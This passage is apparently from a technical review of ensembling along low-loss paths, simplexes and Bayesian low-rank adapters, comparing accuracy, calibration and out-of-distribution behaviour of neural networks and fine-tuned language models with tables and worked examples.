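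An ensemble of three VGG-16 networks had a test error of about 6.2% on CIFAR-10. Adding two vertices to each network to form a triangle reduced the error to about 5.7%. The six new vertices added 60 epochs to the 600 needed for the three networks, but computation increased by more than this, because each training step in the added epochs evaluates five networks. Benton and colleagues therefore compared total training time on one GPU. For almost any given training time on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, training fewer networks and growing simplexes around them worked better. Simplexes also improved ensembles of ResNet-56 networks.

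Given equal training time, the simplex ensembles still took longer to make predictions than the deep ensemble, because they averaged 25 sampled networks (or 25 per simplex, according to the paper's appendix) rather than three. For ResNet-56, each sampled network also needed 100 batches of training data to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics. A deep ensemble with 25 members would take far longer to train but no longer to run, and might well be more accurate.

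There is less evidence on calibration. Benton and colleagues compared the ECE and NLL of simplexes with those of deep ensembles, mainly on corrupted images. All methods were so overconfident on these images that the researchers applied temperature scaling before comparing NLL, and the simplexes then generally did best. On a small regression problem with gaps between clusters of data, the simplex gave wider uncertainty bands in the gaps than either a deep ensemble of five networks or sampling in the plane of a curve. The researchers judged the wider bands more realistic.

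The method was of little benefit to a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Training was unstable, and the simplex's volume was only about 10⁻²¹. The resulting ensemble was slightly more accurate than a deep ensemble but had a slightly worse NLL.

### Learning a whole subspace in one run

Simplex growing still starts from a fully trained network. In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, presented at the same conference, Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) instead train all the vertices together from random weights. In the simplest case, the subspace is a straight line between two sets of weights, ω₁ and ω₂. Both ends move during training, like the control points of Dold and colleagues' free Bézier curve. The procedure also works for one-bend Bézier curves and simplexes.

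An extra term in the loss keeps the ends apart:

β (ω₁ · ω₂)² / (‖ω₁‖² ‖ω₂‖²)

The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles, and close to zero for independently trained networks. Wortsman and colleagues chose the angle over the distance because the weights of a network with batch normalisation can often be scaled up or down without changing its outputs, so rewarding distance could just make the weights larger.

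For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ends of the line were about 40 apart without the penalty and 127 apart with β = 1, compared with 173 for independent networks. Averaging the predictions of two networks from the line was also less accurate without the penalty, which suggests that their predictions were too similar.

With the penalty, two networks from near opposite ends of the line approached, matched or exceeded the accuracy of two independently trained networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Training the line took roughly as much computation as training one network, or half as much as training the independent pair. Both ensembles run two networks per prediction, so this method saves training time without slowing prediction, unlike fast geometric ensembling and simplexes. However, training a whole line can take more epochs. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, the networks on the ResNet-50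 line were slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, so Wortsman and colleagues trained both for 200.

Six networks sampled at random from a simplex with six vertices formed a less accurate ensemble than two networks from opposite ends of a line. This is probably because random mixtures of six vertices cluster near the centre. If the vertices are all equally far apart, the distance between two random mixtures is typically only about a third of the distance between two vertices. A uniform average over a low-loss region can therefore consist mostly of similar networks, even when the region is large.

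The method's main calibration result is that the single network at the centre of the subspace had a lower ECE than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet after 100, 200 and 300 epochs. It also coped better with wrong labels in the training data and was usually more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the accuracy to its central position, since networks in the middle of a wide low-loss region tend to generalise better than those near its edge. The central network's confidence may be better calibrated, but averaging weights produces only one prediction, so there is no disagreement between networks from which to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

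Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether two networks can make usefully different predictions without a loss barrier on the straight line between them. They trained a line of Wide ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs and took two networks from just beyond its ends. Neither was more accurate than a network trained for 100 epochs, but together they beat an ensemble of two 100-epoch networks. The training time was too long for a fair comparison of efficiency, but the result shows that networks can be diverse without a barrier between them.

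### Predicting the output of a network on a path

Most of these methods save training time but are slow at prediction because they average many networks. In *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023) aim to shorten prediction. They first train two networks and a Bézier curve between them. They then train a small third network, called a bridge, to predict the output of the network at the curve's midpoint, so the midpoint network no longer has to run.

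A bridge takes its input from an intermediate layer of the trained networks, which have to run anyway. One type of bridge uses features from both endpoints, and the other uses features from only one. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bridge's output and the midpoint network's output. On CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, the endpoint and midpoint networks fit the training images almost perfectly, so their outputs on those images are nearly identical and a bridge could learn to copy the endpoint. To prevent this, Yun and colleagues used mixup, which blends images to create inputs on which the networks' outputs differ.

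They chose the midpoint because it was the most useful addition to the two endpoints on ImageNet. Adding more networks from the same curve did not significantly improve results further. Garipov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their 50 networks clearly beat the two endpoints, but they did not test how much of that gain would have come from adding only the midpoint.

The next table gives the NLL after temperature scaling when a third member joins an ensemble of two ResNets. The small bridge uses both endpoints and adds 6% to 9% of the computation of a full network.

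| Data | Two networks | With small bridge | With real midpoint network | With third independent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.233 | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.499 | 1.394 | 1.436 | 1.425 |
| ImageNet | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.854 | 0.862 |

The last two columns compare adding the midpoint of a low-loss path with adding a third independent network. The third network lowered the NLL more on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the midpoint lowered it more on ImageNet, and the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100. Differences in ECE were small. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.027 for two networks to 0.025 with the bridge, 0.021 with the midpoint and 0.024 with the third network.

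The bridge beat the network it was trained to imitate on three of the four data sets, so it must contribute something other than an exact copy of the midpoint's predictions. On CIFAR-100, the bridge's outputs had an R² of 0.84 with those of the midpoint network, where 1 would be a perfect match. A bridge trained for a different path reached 0.79, and the real midpoint of a different path only 0.73. Bridges thus seem to learn mostly what midpoint networks have in common. Mixup may also help, since Yun and colleagues trained bridges without it only on ImageNet, which was also the only data set where the real midpoint won. When they repeated the experiments with batch normalisation, however, the real midpoint also beat the small bridge on Tiny ImageNet, by 1.306 to 1.315.

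Yun and colleagues also combined four independent networks with the midpoints of all six paths between them, for a total of ten networks. By the deep-ensemble-equivalent score of Ashukha and colleagues, this ensemble performed as well as 5.1 independent networks on CIFAR-10, 8.2 on CIFAR-100, 9.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 16.6 on ImageNet. Ten independent networks would therefore have been better on the first three data sets, and equally fast at prediction. The ensemble outperformed ten independent networks only on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks had fitted their training data much less closely than the others, so training the curves may have helped by also continuing the training of the networks.

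Yun and colleagues also reordered the units of one endpoint to match the other before training each curve on ImageNet, because the bridge could not otherwise predict the midpoint well. They did not do this on the other data sets. They say that on easy ones such as CIFAR-10, reordering makes the midpoint too similar to the endpoints to help the ensemble.

Bridges that use only one endpoint require running only one full network at prediction time. On Tiny ImageNet, one network with three small bridges had an NLL of 1.395 and an accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 1.499 and 65.5% for two full networks, and needed only 15% more computation than one network. On ImageNet, the same combination had an NLL of 0.905, which was better than one network (0.936) but worse than two (0.883). The savings apply only to prediction, since the three bridges require training three more networks and three curves.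 This type of bridge also sees an image only through one network's features, so it cannot recover information that those features lack but another network would have extracted. Disagreement between the bridge and the network that supplies its features is therefore weaker evidence of epistemic uncertainty than disagreement between two networks that each process the image.

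## Paths between fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model for a task means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, which often makes it overconfident. For image classifiers, averaging networks from several modes generally works better than sampling around one. But in studies of fine-tuned language models, Bayesian methods that stay near one mode were much better calibrated than deep ensembles. Most of this gap seems to come from badly overfitted ensembles, so averaging along a path between modes may still help.

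### Low-rank adapters

LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has n rows and d columns, B is n × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small, often 8. A square matrix with 3,584 rows has 12.8 million entries, while A and B together have 57,344 at rank 8. Training starts with A random and B zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. The trained A and B form an adapter.

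Adapters make ensembles practical for large models because all members can share one copy of the large model. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023), the 13-billion-parameter model takes up 25 GB, while each adapter needs only 30 MB. Each prediction still requires a full pass through the large model for every adapter.

Different adapters can compute the same function. For any invertible r × r matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA. The simplest case flips the signs of both A and B. Halfway along the straight line between an adapter and its flipped copy, both matrices are zero and all the fine-tuning is lost. Between two unrelated adapters, the midpoint adds

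¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

to the pretrained weights. Each learned correction enters at a quarter of its strength, along with two mixed products that played no part in training either adapter. A loss barrier on the straight line is therefore no surprise. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) had already found one for another kind of small adapter. That study reports that performance generally held up on straight lines between fully fine-tuned models, but dropped significantly between adapters with different starting weights.

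### Why one mode seemed better than several

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, apply variational inference to the matrix A. Each entry of A gets a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, while B keeps a single value per entry:

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω∘E)

M holds the means, Ω holds the standard deviations, E is fresh random noise, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If B were random too, the model's outputs would fluctuate strongly at the start of training. The training loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian prior, which helps keep the weights from fitting the examples too closely. At prediction time, BLoB averages the predictions from ten draws of the weights.

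*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScalaBL, which treats far fewer parameters as random than BLoB does. It places a vector s of r numbers between LoRA's two matrices, so that W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, and fits a Gaussian to s alone. This adapts the subspace inference of Izmailov and colleagues, replacing its fixed directions with A and B. On Qwen2.5 7B, ScalaBL adds 912 parameters to LoRA's 3.8 million, while BLoB adds 1.6 million.

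Both methods use multiple-choice questions. The researchers keep only the model's scores for the answer letters and rescale the probabilities so they add up to one, which turns the language model into a classifier. The table gives ScalaBL's results on Winogrande-small, a common-sense test with two possible answers per question and 640 training examples.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
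| Single adapter | 78.9% | 0.201 | 1.94 |
| Ensemble of three | 79.1% | 0.191 | 1.33 |
| BLoB | 78.7% | 0.079 | 0.51 |
| ScalaBL | 78.6% | 0.089 | 0.51 |

The ensemble's NLL was about twice the 0.69 it would have had by giving both answers a probability of 50% every time, even though it chose the right answer 79% of the time. Training ran for 5,000 steps of four examples each, about 31 passes over the data, with little to prevent overfitting. The adapters came to give one answer nearly all the probability, and averaging three of them cannot help on questions where all three strongly favor the wrong answer.

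The results for BLoB on Llama 2 7B, an older model, support the same conclusion. On Winogrande-small, the NLL was 3.17 for a single ordinary adapter, 2.71 for an ensemble of three, 0.91 for the single network at BLoB's mean weights, and 0.63 for BLoB with ten draws. The network at the mean weights, which comes from a single mode and uses no averaging, had about a third of the ensemble's NLL, so most of the gain in likelihood must come from how BLoB trains. Averaging mattered more for calibration. The ECE fell from 0.298 for the ordinary adapter to 0.206 at the mean weights and 0.094 with ten draws.

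That ensemble baseline also has a problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the paper lists an NLL of 0.32 for a single adapter and 0.57 for the ensemble. Wang, Shi and colleagues averaged the members' raw scores instead of their probabilities. The NLL is a convex function of the raw scores, so by Jensen's inequality the ensemble's NLL cannot be higher than the average NLL of its members. Either the members were much worse than the single adapters in the same table, or one of the numbers is wrong.

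Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph showed in 2023 that ensembling and regularisation solve different problems. Their ensembles of five usually had better accuracy and calibration than a single adapter, but on some data sets the NLL still rose steeply during training. On a set of four-option science and mathematics exam questions, the ensemble's NLL reached 4.04, compared with 1.39 for uniform guessing. Weight decay on B of at least 10,000 times the usual setting prevented this rise. Combining weight decay with ensembling consistently gave the best NLL, although weight decay often lowered accuracy.

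Ensembles won some comparisons. When Samplawski and colleagues moved from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, the ensemble of three had the lowest NLL on four of six data sets. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that, on a sentiment task, its ensemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score than a Laplace approximation around one adapter, and only a marginally worse ECE. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) applied MultiSWAG to adapters. It attributes better generalisation to weight averaging and the use of several modes, and better calibration to the Gaussian sampling around those modes.

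Much recent work focuses on the shape of the distribution over adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both matrices random and uses an invertible network to make their distribution more flexible than a Gaussian. *BaLoRA* (2026) lets the noise in A depend on the input. Its mean weights can still be merged into the pretrained model, so a single prediction takes no extra computation. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples adapters with a Markov chain instead.

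### A segmented path through several adapters

In their 2026 study, Dold and colleagues asked whether low-loss paths connect separately trained adapters and whether averaging along them helps. Their method, LoRA-Curve, joins several short Bézier curves end to end. Each control point is a complete adapter. Anchors are the control points where segments meet, so they lie on the path. Handles pull a segment into shape and usually lie off it. With two handles per segment, the adapter at position u between 0 and 1 is

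θ(u) = (1 − u)³θ₀ + 3u(1 − u)²θ₁ + 3u²(1 − u)θ₂ + u³θ₃

where θ₀ and θ₃ are anchors and θ₁ and θ₂ are handles. The next segment starts at θ₃, where the path may turn sharply. In a single long Bézier curve, every control point affects the whole path, which makes it hard to bend around one barrier without disturbing the rest. For the same number of control points, segmented paths did at least as well as single curves, and their advantage grew as the number increased.

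The anchored version uses independently fine-tuned adapters as anchors, keeps them frozen and trains only the handles. The free version trains all the control points together from scratch. Both versions draw a random position on the path for each batch and minimise the loss there, as Garipov and colleagues did. Each handle starts like a new adapter, with a random A and with B at zero, rather than on the line between its anchors. This initialisation is meant to increase diversity. Small random changes to the weights during training steer the path towards flatter regions. Dold and colleagues average the predictions of networks evenly spaced along the path, weighting them equally because this worked better than weighting them by likelihood.

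The LoRA-Curve experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and six question sets: two sizes of Winogrande, BoolQ, and three sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA). On straight lines between three separately trained adapters, the training loss peaked near the middle of each segment. Anchored curves with one handle per segment lowered these barriers but did not remove them. Free curves were the flattest, but their anchors are learned rather than fixed at separately trained adapters. Only the anchored curves therefore test whether such adapters are connected, and they provide partial evidence of a connection.

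Dold and colleagues also prove that the loss cannot jump along the path, because the gradient and the path's speed limit how fast it changes. This is true of any smooth path, including a straight line over a loss barrier, so the result does not show that the loss stays low.

The free curves' low training loss did not always generalize to new questions. With nine anchors and two handles per segment, the free curve had a test log-likelihood of −0.298 and an accuracy of 87.6% on BoolQ, compared with −0.273 and 89.5% for the anchored curve. It also did worse on Winogrande-medium, but about as well on ARC-Challenge. A free curve can take any shape that an anchored one can, so Dold and colleagues attribute the difference to the training process. Training each anchor separately may also protect against overfitting, because every anchor must work well alone.

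### Likelihood, calibration and disagreement

The next table compares a deep ensemble of nine adapters, an anchored curve with two handles per segment through the same nine adapters, and BLoB. The ranges are two standard deviations across training runs. The study gives no mutual information for BLoB.

| Data set | Method | Log-likelihood | ECE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | BLoB | −0.485 ± 0.016 | 0.072 ± 0.012 | – |
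| Winogrande-small | Ensemble | −0.493 ± 0.021 | 0.069 ± 0.008 | 0.047 ± 0.024 |
| Winogrande-small | Curve | −0.450 ± 0.026 | 0.039 ± 0.026 | 0.124 ± 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | BLoB | −0.278 ± 0.013 | 0.034 ± 0.014 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | Ensemble | −0.287 ± 0.023 | 0.046 ± 0.015 | 0.051 ± 0.012 |
| ARC-Challenge | Curve | −0.267 ± 0.046 | 0.041 ± 0.016 | 0.074 ± 0.007 |
| BoolQ | BLoB | −0.225 ± 0.010 | 0.015 ± 0.007 | – |
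| BoolQ | Ensemble | −0.253 ± 0.006 | 0.017 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.003 |
| BoolQ | Curve | −0.273 ± 0.006 | 0.038 ± 0.010 | 0.073 ± 0.008 |

On Winogrande-small, the ensemble now nearly matches BLoB. The main change is better training, which uses early stopping on held-out examples, a different learning-rate schedule and the random weight changes. Even a single adapter trained this way had a log-likelihood of −0.583, far better than the −1.33 of the ensemble of three in the ScalaBL study. BLoB was still clearly ahead of the ensemble on BoolQ and ahead by less on OpenBookQA. It ran with its original settings, so it might also have gained from early stopping. These results don't show that several modes are generally better than one for adapters.

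The curve leads in log-likelihood on Winogrande-small by a margin that is large compared with the variation between runs. On ARC-Challenge the ranges overlap heavily, and BLoB has the lowest ECE. On BoolQ the curve is clearly worse than the ensemble in both log-likelihood and ECE, although its networks disagree more than four times as much as the ensemble's. Its log-likelihood there fell as the path got longer, from −0.251 with three anchors to −0.258 with five and −0.273 with nine. Accuracy with nine anchors was almost the same as the ensemble's (89.5% against 89.7%), so the curve may have become underconfident, which temperature scaling could correct.

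Results on the other three data sets were mixed. The curve's predictions were slightly better than the ensemble's on ARC-Easy, worse on OpenBookQA and about as good on Winogrande-medium. The curve had higher mutual information than the ensemble on all six data sets. The path therefore reliably increases disagreement but does not reliably improve predictions.

The choice of data sets may hide some differences. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that fine-tuning barely improves a modern model on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA or BoolQ, because the pretrained model already answers most of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, but from 51.1% to 76.0% on Winogrande-small, where the adapters had much more to learn and their predictions had much more room to differ.

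Samplawski and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on Winogrande training sets of increasing size. Bayesian methods had an advantage on small sets, but all the methods' results converged as the data grew. The LoRA-Curve results fit this pattern, since the curve clearly beat the ensemble on Winogrande-small, which has 640 training examples, and tied with it on Winogrande-medium, which has 2,560. On OpenBookQA, a single adapter with temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB. Samplawski and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use it for temperature scaling. The LoRA-Curve comparison did not include temperature scaling, which might remove some of the curve's advantage on Winogrande-small.

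### What the path costs

A path with N anchors and m handles per segment has (N − 1)(m + 1) + 1 control points. With nine anchors and two handles per segment, that is 8 × 3 + 1 = 25. Dold and colleagues evaluate one network for each control point and one between each neighbouring pair, which gives M = 2 × 25 − 1 = 49 networks.

| Method | Stored adapters | Networks run per prediction | Training steps |
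|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of nine | 9 | 9 | 45,000 |
| Curve with five anchors | 13 | 25 | 35,000 |
| Curve with nine anchors | 25 | 49 | 55,000 |

Training takes 5,000 steps for each anchor and 10,000 for the curve. The 25 adapters need little storage, since they have about 100 million parameters in total, compared with 7.65 billion in the model. Prediction is a problem because the nine-anchor curve needs 49 passes through the model, more than five times as many as the ensemble. Neighbouring networks on a path usually make similar predictions, so a coarser grid might work nearly as well.

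The curve compares better with the ensemble on training steps. Its 55,000 steps would be enough to train 11 independent adapters. Going from three to nine adapters improved the ensemble's log-likelihood on Winogrande-small from −0.520 to −0.493, so two more would probably not raise it to the curve's −0.450. The five-anchor curve, which needs fewer training steps than the nine-adapter ensemble, beat it on Winogrande-small (−0.471) and ARC-Easy and came within 0.005 of it on the other four data sets. An anchored path may therefore be worthwhile when training is the bottleneck and the model will make few predictions, but this is rarely true of a widely used language model.

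Free curves take less time to train than anchored ones. On Winogrande-medium, a complete run with nine anchors took 1 hour 35 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 3 hours 40 minutes for the anchored version. Both times include evaluation.

### Pushing weights or predictions apart

Dold and colleagues first tried to increase diversity by pushing the control points apart in weight space. They penalised the squared cosine of the angle between each pair, as Wortsman and colleagues had done to separate the two ends of a line. The control points spread out, but the results on test questions were inconsistent. Distance in weight space had little to do with how much the predictions differed, and a strong penalty often moved control points into regions of higher loss.

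The symmetry of adapters is one possible explanation. In a rank-2 adapter BA, where A has rows a₁ and a₂ and B has columns b₁ and b₂, swapping both the rows and the columns leaves BA unchanged, because b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ is the same in either order. But the dot product of the original and swapped weights is 2(a₁·a₂) + 2(b₁·b₂), which is zero if the rows are at right angles and the columns are too. Under the penalty, the two adapters then count as perfectly diverse, although they make identical predictions.

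Weight repulsion can avoid this trap. *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)* (Doan, Shamsi and colleagues, 2024) compares two adapters by their products BA, so equivalent adapters count as identical. The researchers fine-tuned an image model with five adapters, using an update that combines repulsion with gradients shared between the adapters. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for a plain ensemble of adapters, and on ImageNet it was 78.2%, compared with 77.3%. On the three other data sets, the difference was smaller than the margin of error. Part of the gain may come from the shared gradients.

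Dold and colleagues solved the problem by comparing predictions instead. At each training step, they choose two points half the path's length apart, wrapping around at the end, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS between their predictions. They then add this penalty to the average loss of the two networks:

0.2 × max(0.05 − JS, 0)

The penalty disappears once the divergence reaches 0.05. On a question with two options, this happens, for example, when one network gives an answer a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it 0.64. The penalty never exceeds 0.01, so reducing it cannot offset a large loss of accuracy. In tests on free curves, the penalty raised mutual information while log-likelihood stayed about the same or improved slightly. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement usually harmed large image classifiers. The cap probably prevented such harm here, but it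 also limits what the penalty can achieve.

Dold and colleagues also tried to make the networks disagree on questions they had damaged by removing some tokens (pieces of text) or replacing them with random ones. The networks disagreed much more on these inputs, but predictions on real questions did not improve significantly. They think the damaged text was too unlike anything in the task. The method also needed four passes through the model per training step.

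Simpler choices also affect diversity. Fort and colleagues found that for networks trained from scratch, different starting weights matter more than the order of the training data. For adapters, which all start from the same pretrained model, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that data order contributed more, at least on one set of common-sense questions. *POETS* (2026) reports that ensemble members disagree more when the rank rises from 16 to 256 and when each member trains on its own random resampling of the data. But *LoRA-Ensemble* warns that too high a rank can harm calibration. *ST-LoRA* (2026) collects adapters from a single training run for labelling regions of farm images. It found that the adapters became more diverse with a learning-rate schedule also used in snapshot ensembles.

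Disagreement has a more direct use in active learning, which uses a model's predictions to select the examples that people label next. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* started each model with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added ten more. It selected the examples with the highest predictive entropy for single adapters, and those with the highest mutual information for Bayesian methods and ensembles. On a task that involves matching plotted curves to equations, all the Bayesian methods and ensembles except the Laplace approximation had a lower NLL than the single adapters. ScalaBL did especially well, and deep ensembles were also strong. Dold and colleagues did not test their curves in active learning, although high mutual information is the most consistent advantage they found.

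## Behaviour on shifted and out-of-distribution inputs

The networks on a path should disagree on inputs whose answers the training data do not determine. Ordinary test data contain few such inputs because they come from the same source as the training data, so distribution shift is a harder test. Shifts range from blurred photographs of familiar objects to entirely different kinds of input, and a method that works under one kind of shift may fail under another.

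### Three tasks and their measures

One task is to stay calibrated on corrupted inputs. A blurred image of a cat still has a correct label, so log-likelihood, the Brier score and ECE still apply. A fair test fits any temperature on uncorrupted images only, because in practice nobody knows in advance how the inputs will change.

Detecting foreign inputs is a different task because they belong to none of the classes. A classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label for a picture of a house number, so the log-likelihood is undefined for that picture. A detector needs a score that is higher for foreign inputs, such as the entropy of the averaged prediction or the mutual information. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.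 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and two foreign ones score 0.05 and 0.20. The foreign input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Doubling every score would not change the AUROC, so a detector can have a high AUROC without being calibrated.

The third task applies to networks that predict a number. Their error bars should widen in regions without training data. This can be measured by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the error bars, computed separately for those regions. Coverage should be judged together with the width of the bars, since infinitely wide bars cover everything. Izmailov and colleagues warn in their 2019 study of subspaces that log-likelihood on benchmark data does not necessarily test this behaviour, and that overconfident methods can score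 better. A random split of the data puts most test points close to training points, where wide error bars only lower the score.

### Error bars away from the data

The most direct evidence on paths comes from a small regression problem in the same study. Izmailov and colleagues used a network with random weights to generate 400 noisy points in three clusters, with x in [−7.2, −4.8], [−1.2, 1.2] and [4.8, 7.2]. They trained networks of the same design on these points and sampled the posterior in three subspaces.

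In a ten-dimensional random subspace, uncertainty hardly grew with distance from the data. It did grow in the ten-dimensional trajectory subspace, which follows the main directions of late training. Uncertainty adapted most to distance from the data in the plane containing a low-loss path, even though that plane has only two dimensions. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that this plane probably contains the greatest variety of good models.

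SWAG behaved much like the trajectory subspace. Variational inference over all the weights fitted the data poorly and gave nearly uniform error bars, except very far from the data. A Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression method that uses no neural network, gave reasonable error bars near the data, but they widened so quickly farther out that Izmailov and colleagues considered it underconfident.

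The experiment has weaknesses as evidence for paths. The curve plane draws on two separately trained networks, while the other two subspaces are built around one, so the second network may account for much of the extra variety. Comparison with a deep ensemble of two or three networks would have tested this. The error bars' width also depends on the posterior temperature, which changes how far the samples spread.

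The growth in uncertainty far outside the data is also less impressive than it looks. ReLU networks become linear in their inputs far from the data, so the predictions of two networks with slightly different slopes keep diverging. The networks in this experiment took both x and x² as inputs, which makes their predictions diverge faster. A difference of 0.01 in the slope for x² changes the prediction by about 0.5 at x = 7 and by 4 at x = 20. The gaps between clusters are a stricter test because the functions have to fit the data on both sides.

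Izmailov and colleagues judged the results by eye. Benton and colleagues did the same on a similar problem, where they preferred the wider error bars of simplexes to those of the curve plane. Both groups generated their data from a known function, so they could have measured coverage in the gaps. Without that measurement, it is unclear whether the wider error bars are more accurate.

### Corrupted images

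*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) made calibration under shift a standard test by comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods in a large benchmark. According to Fort and colleagues' summary, deep ensembles tended to outperform approximate Bayesian networks in both accuracy and uncertainty estimation, particularly on shifted data. A separate benchmark from the same year gave the same result.

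Fort and colleagues attribute this to functional diversity. Suppose five networks classify a corrupted image of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". If all five give "dog" a probability of 0.99, so does their average, and its NLL is 4.61. If two of them instead give "cat" a probability of 0.99, the average gives "cat" 0.40 and the NLL falls to 0.91. The average still wrongly favours "dog", but much less confidently.

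CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 types of corruption at five intensities. In tests on this dataset, the extra disagreement among independently trained networks grew under corruption, and combining independent training with sampling around each solution again worked best. Results on corrupted ImageNet photographs were similar.

The main evidence for low-loss regions comes from Benton and colleagues, who compared their simplexes with deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of one corruption. They call the corruption Gaussian noise in the paper's text but Gaussian blur in the caption. The simplexes were the most accurate at every intensity and, after temperature scaling, also had the lowest NLL.

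Each ensemble included several independently trained networks, but the simplexes did not connect them, so the experiment does not test averaging along a path.

The same limit applies to MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov found to outperform deep ensembles on corrupted images when both used only a few modes. Calatrava and colleagues' flatter curves do connect separate networks, but the gains on blurred photographs came from the midpoint network alone, not from an average.

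### Foreign images and unusual questions

Fort and colleagues also showed their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits these images. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the networks' predictions. Their printed formula does not divide by the number of networks, so the last column divides the reported values by five to give the mutual information the formula implies.

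| Source of the five networks | Reported divergence | Divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| One training run | 0.153 | 0.031 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 0.007 |

On house numbers, independent networks disagreed about two and a half times as much as the most varied samples around one solution. This does not by itself make them better detectors, because they also disagree more on CIFAR-10 images. Detection depends on how much the scores for the two sets of images overlap, which an average over the house numbers cannot show. If the computation followed the printed formula, even the independent networks' disagreement was modest, at about 5% of the maximum mutual information for five networks.

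Fort and colleagues did not include their low-loss path in this test, but Dold and colleagues did examine a path in their 2026 study of fine-tuned language models. They used Gemini, Google's language model, to write eight unusual multiple-choice questions, then plotted how the answer probabilities changed along LoRA-Curve, their path through several adapters.

Three of the questions have one correct answer, three have three correct answers, and two have none. One of the last two asks which choice is correct and offers "this one" four times. Its probability moved smoothly from one answer to another along the path. The other asks what caused "the event described above", although no event appears. All the methods sometimes failed on such extreme cases, and Dold and colleagues give the question about the missing event as an example.

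Smooth changes occur along any continuous path, whether or not the question makes sense, so they are not evidence of good uncertainty estimates. To measure how well mutual information detects foreign questions, one would compute its AUROC on many ordinary and many foreign questions. Eight questions are too few for this, and some of them are not foreign. For example, finding x in 3x = 12 would fit into an ordinary school test.

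High mutual information would be the wrong response to some of the eight questions. If a question has three correct answers, more training data will not reveal which one the question setter wants. Ideally, every network would spread its probability over all three in the same way. The entropy would then be high, but the mutual information would be zero, as with the smudged digit.

Researchers can train networks to disagree on chosen inputs, and Dold and colleagues did this with damaged text. But a penalty that raises disagreement on random tokens may not raise it on a sensible question about an unfamiliar subject, so out-of-distribution detection has to be tested on kinds of input that were not used in training.

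### When a more accurate posterior makes predictions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that approximating the posterior more closely can reduce accuracy on shifted inputs. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input unchanged. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC network's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

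Their explanation starts with the pixels near the border of MNIST images. The digits sit in the middle, so many of these pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight. For a pixel that is always zero, the product is always zero, so the weight does not affect the likelihood and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each posterior sample therefore contains weights for those pixels drawn at random from the prior.

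Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives a total input of −1 from the digit, so its output is zero. It is also connected to 100 border pixels, and each of those weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value that Izmailov and colleagues used for MNIST. A corruption raises all 100 pixels from 0 to 1. The unit's input changes by the sum of the 100 random weights, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. In about 16% of the sampled networks, the input rises by more than 1, which switches the unit on.

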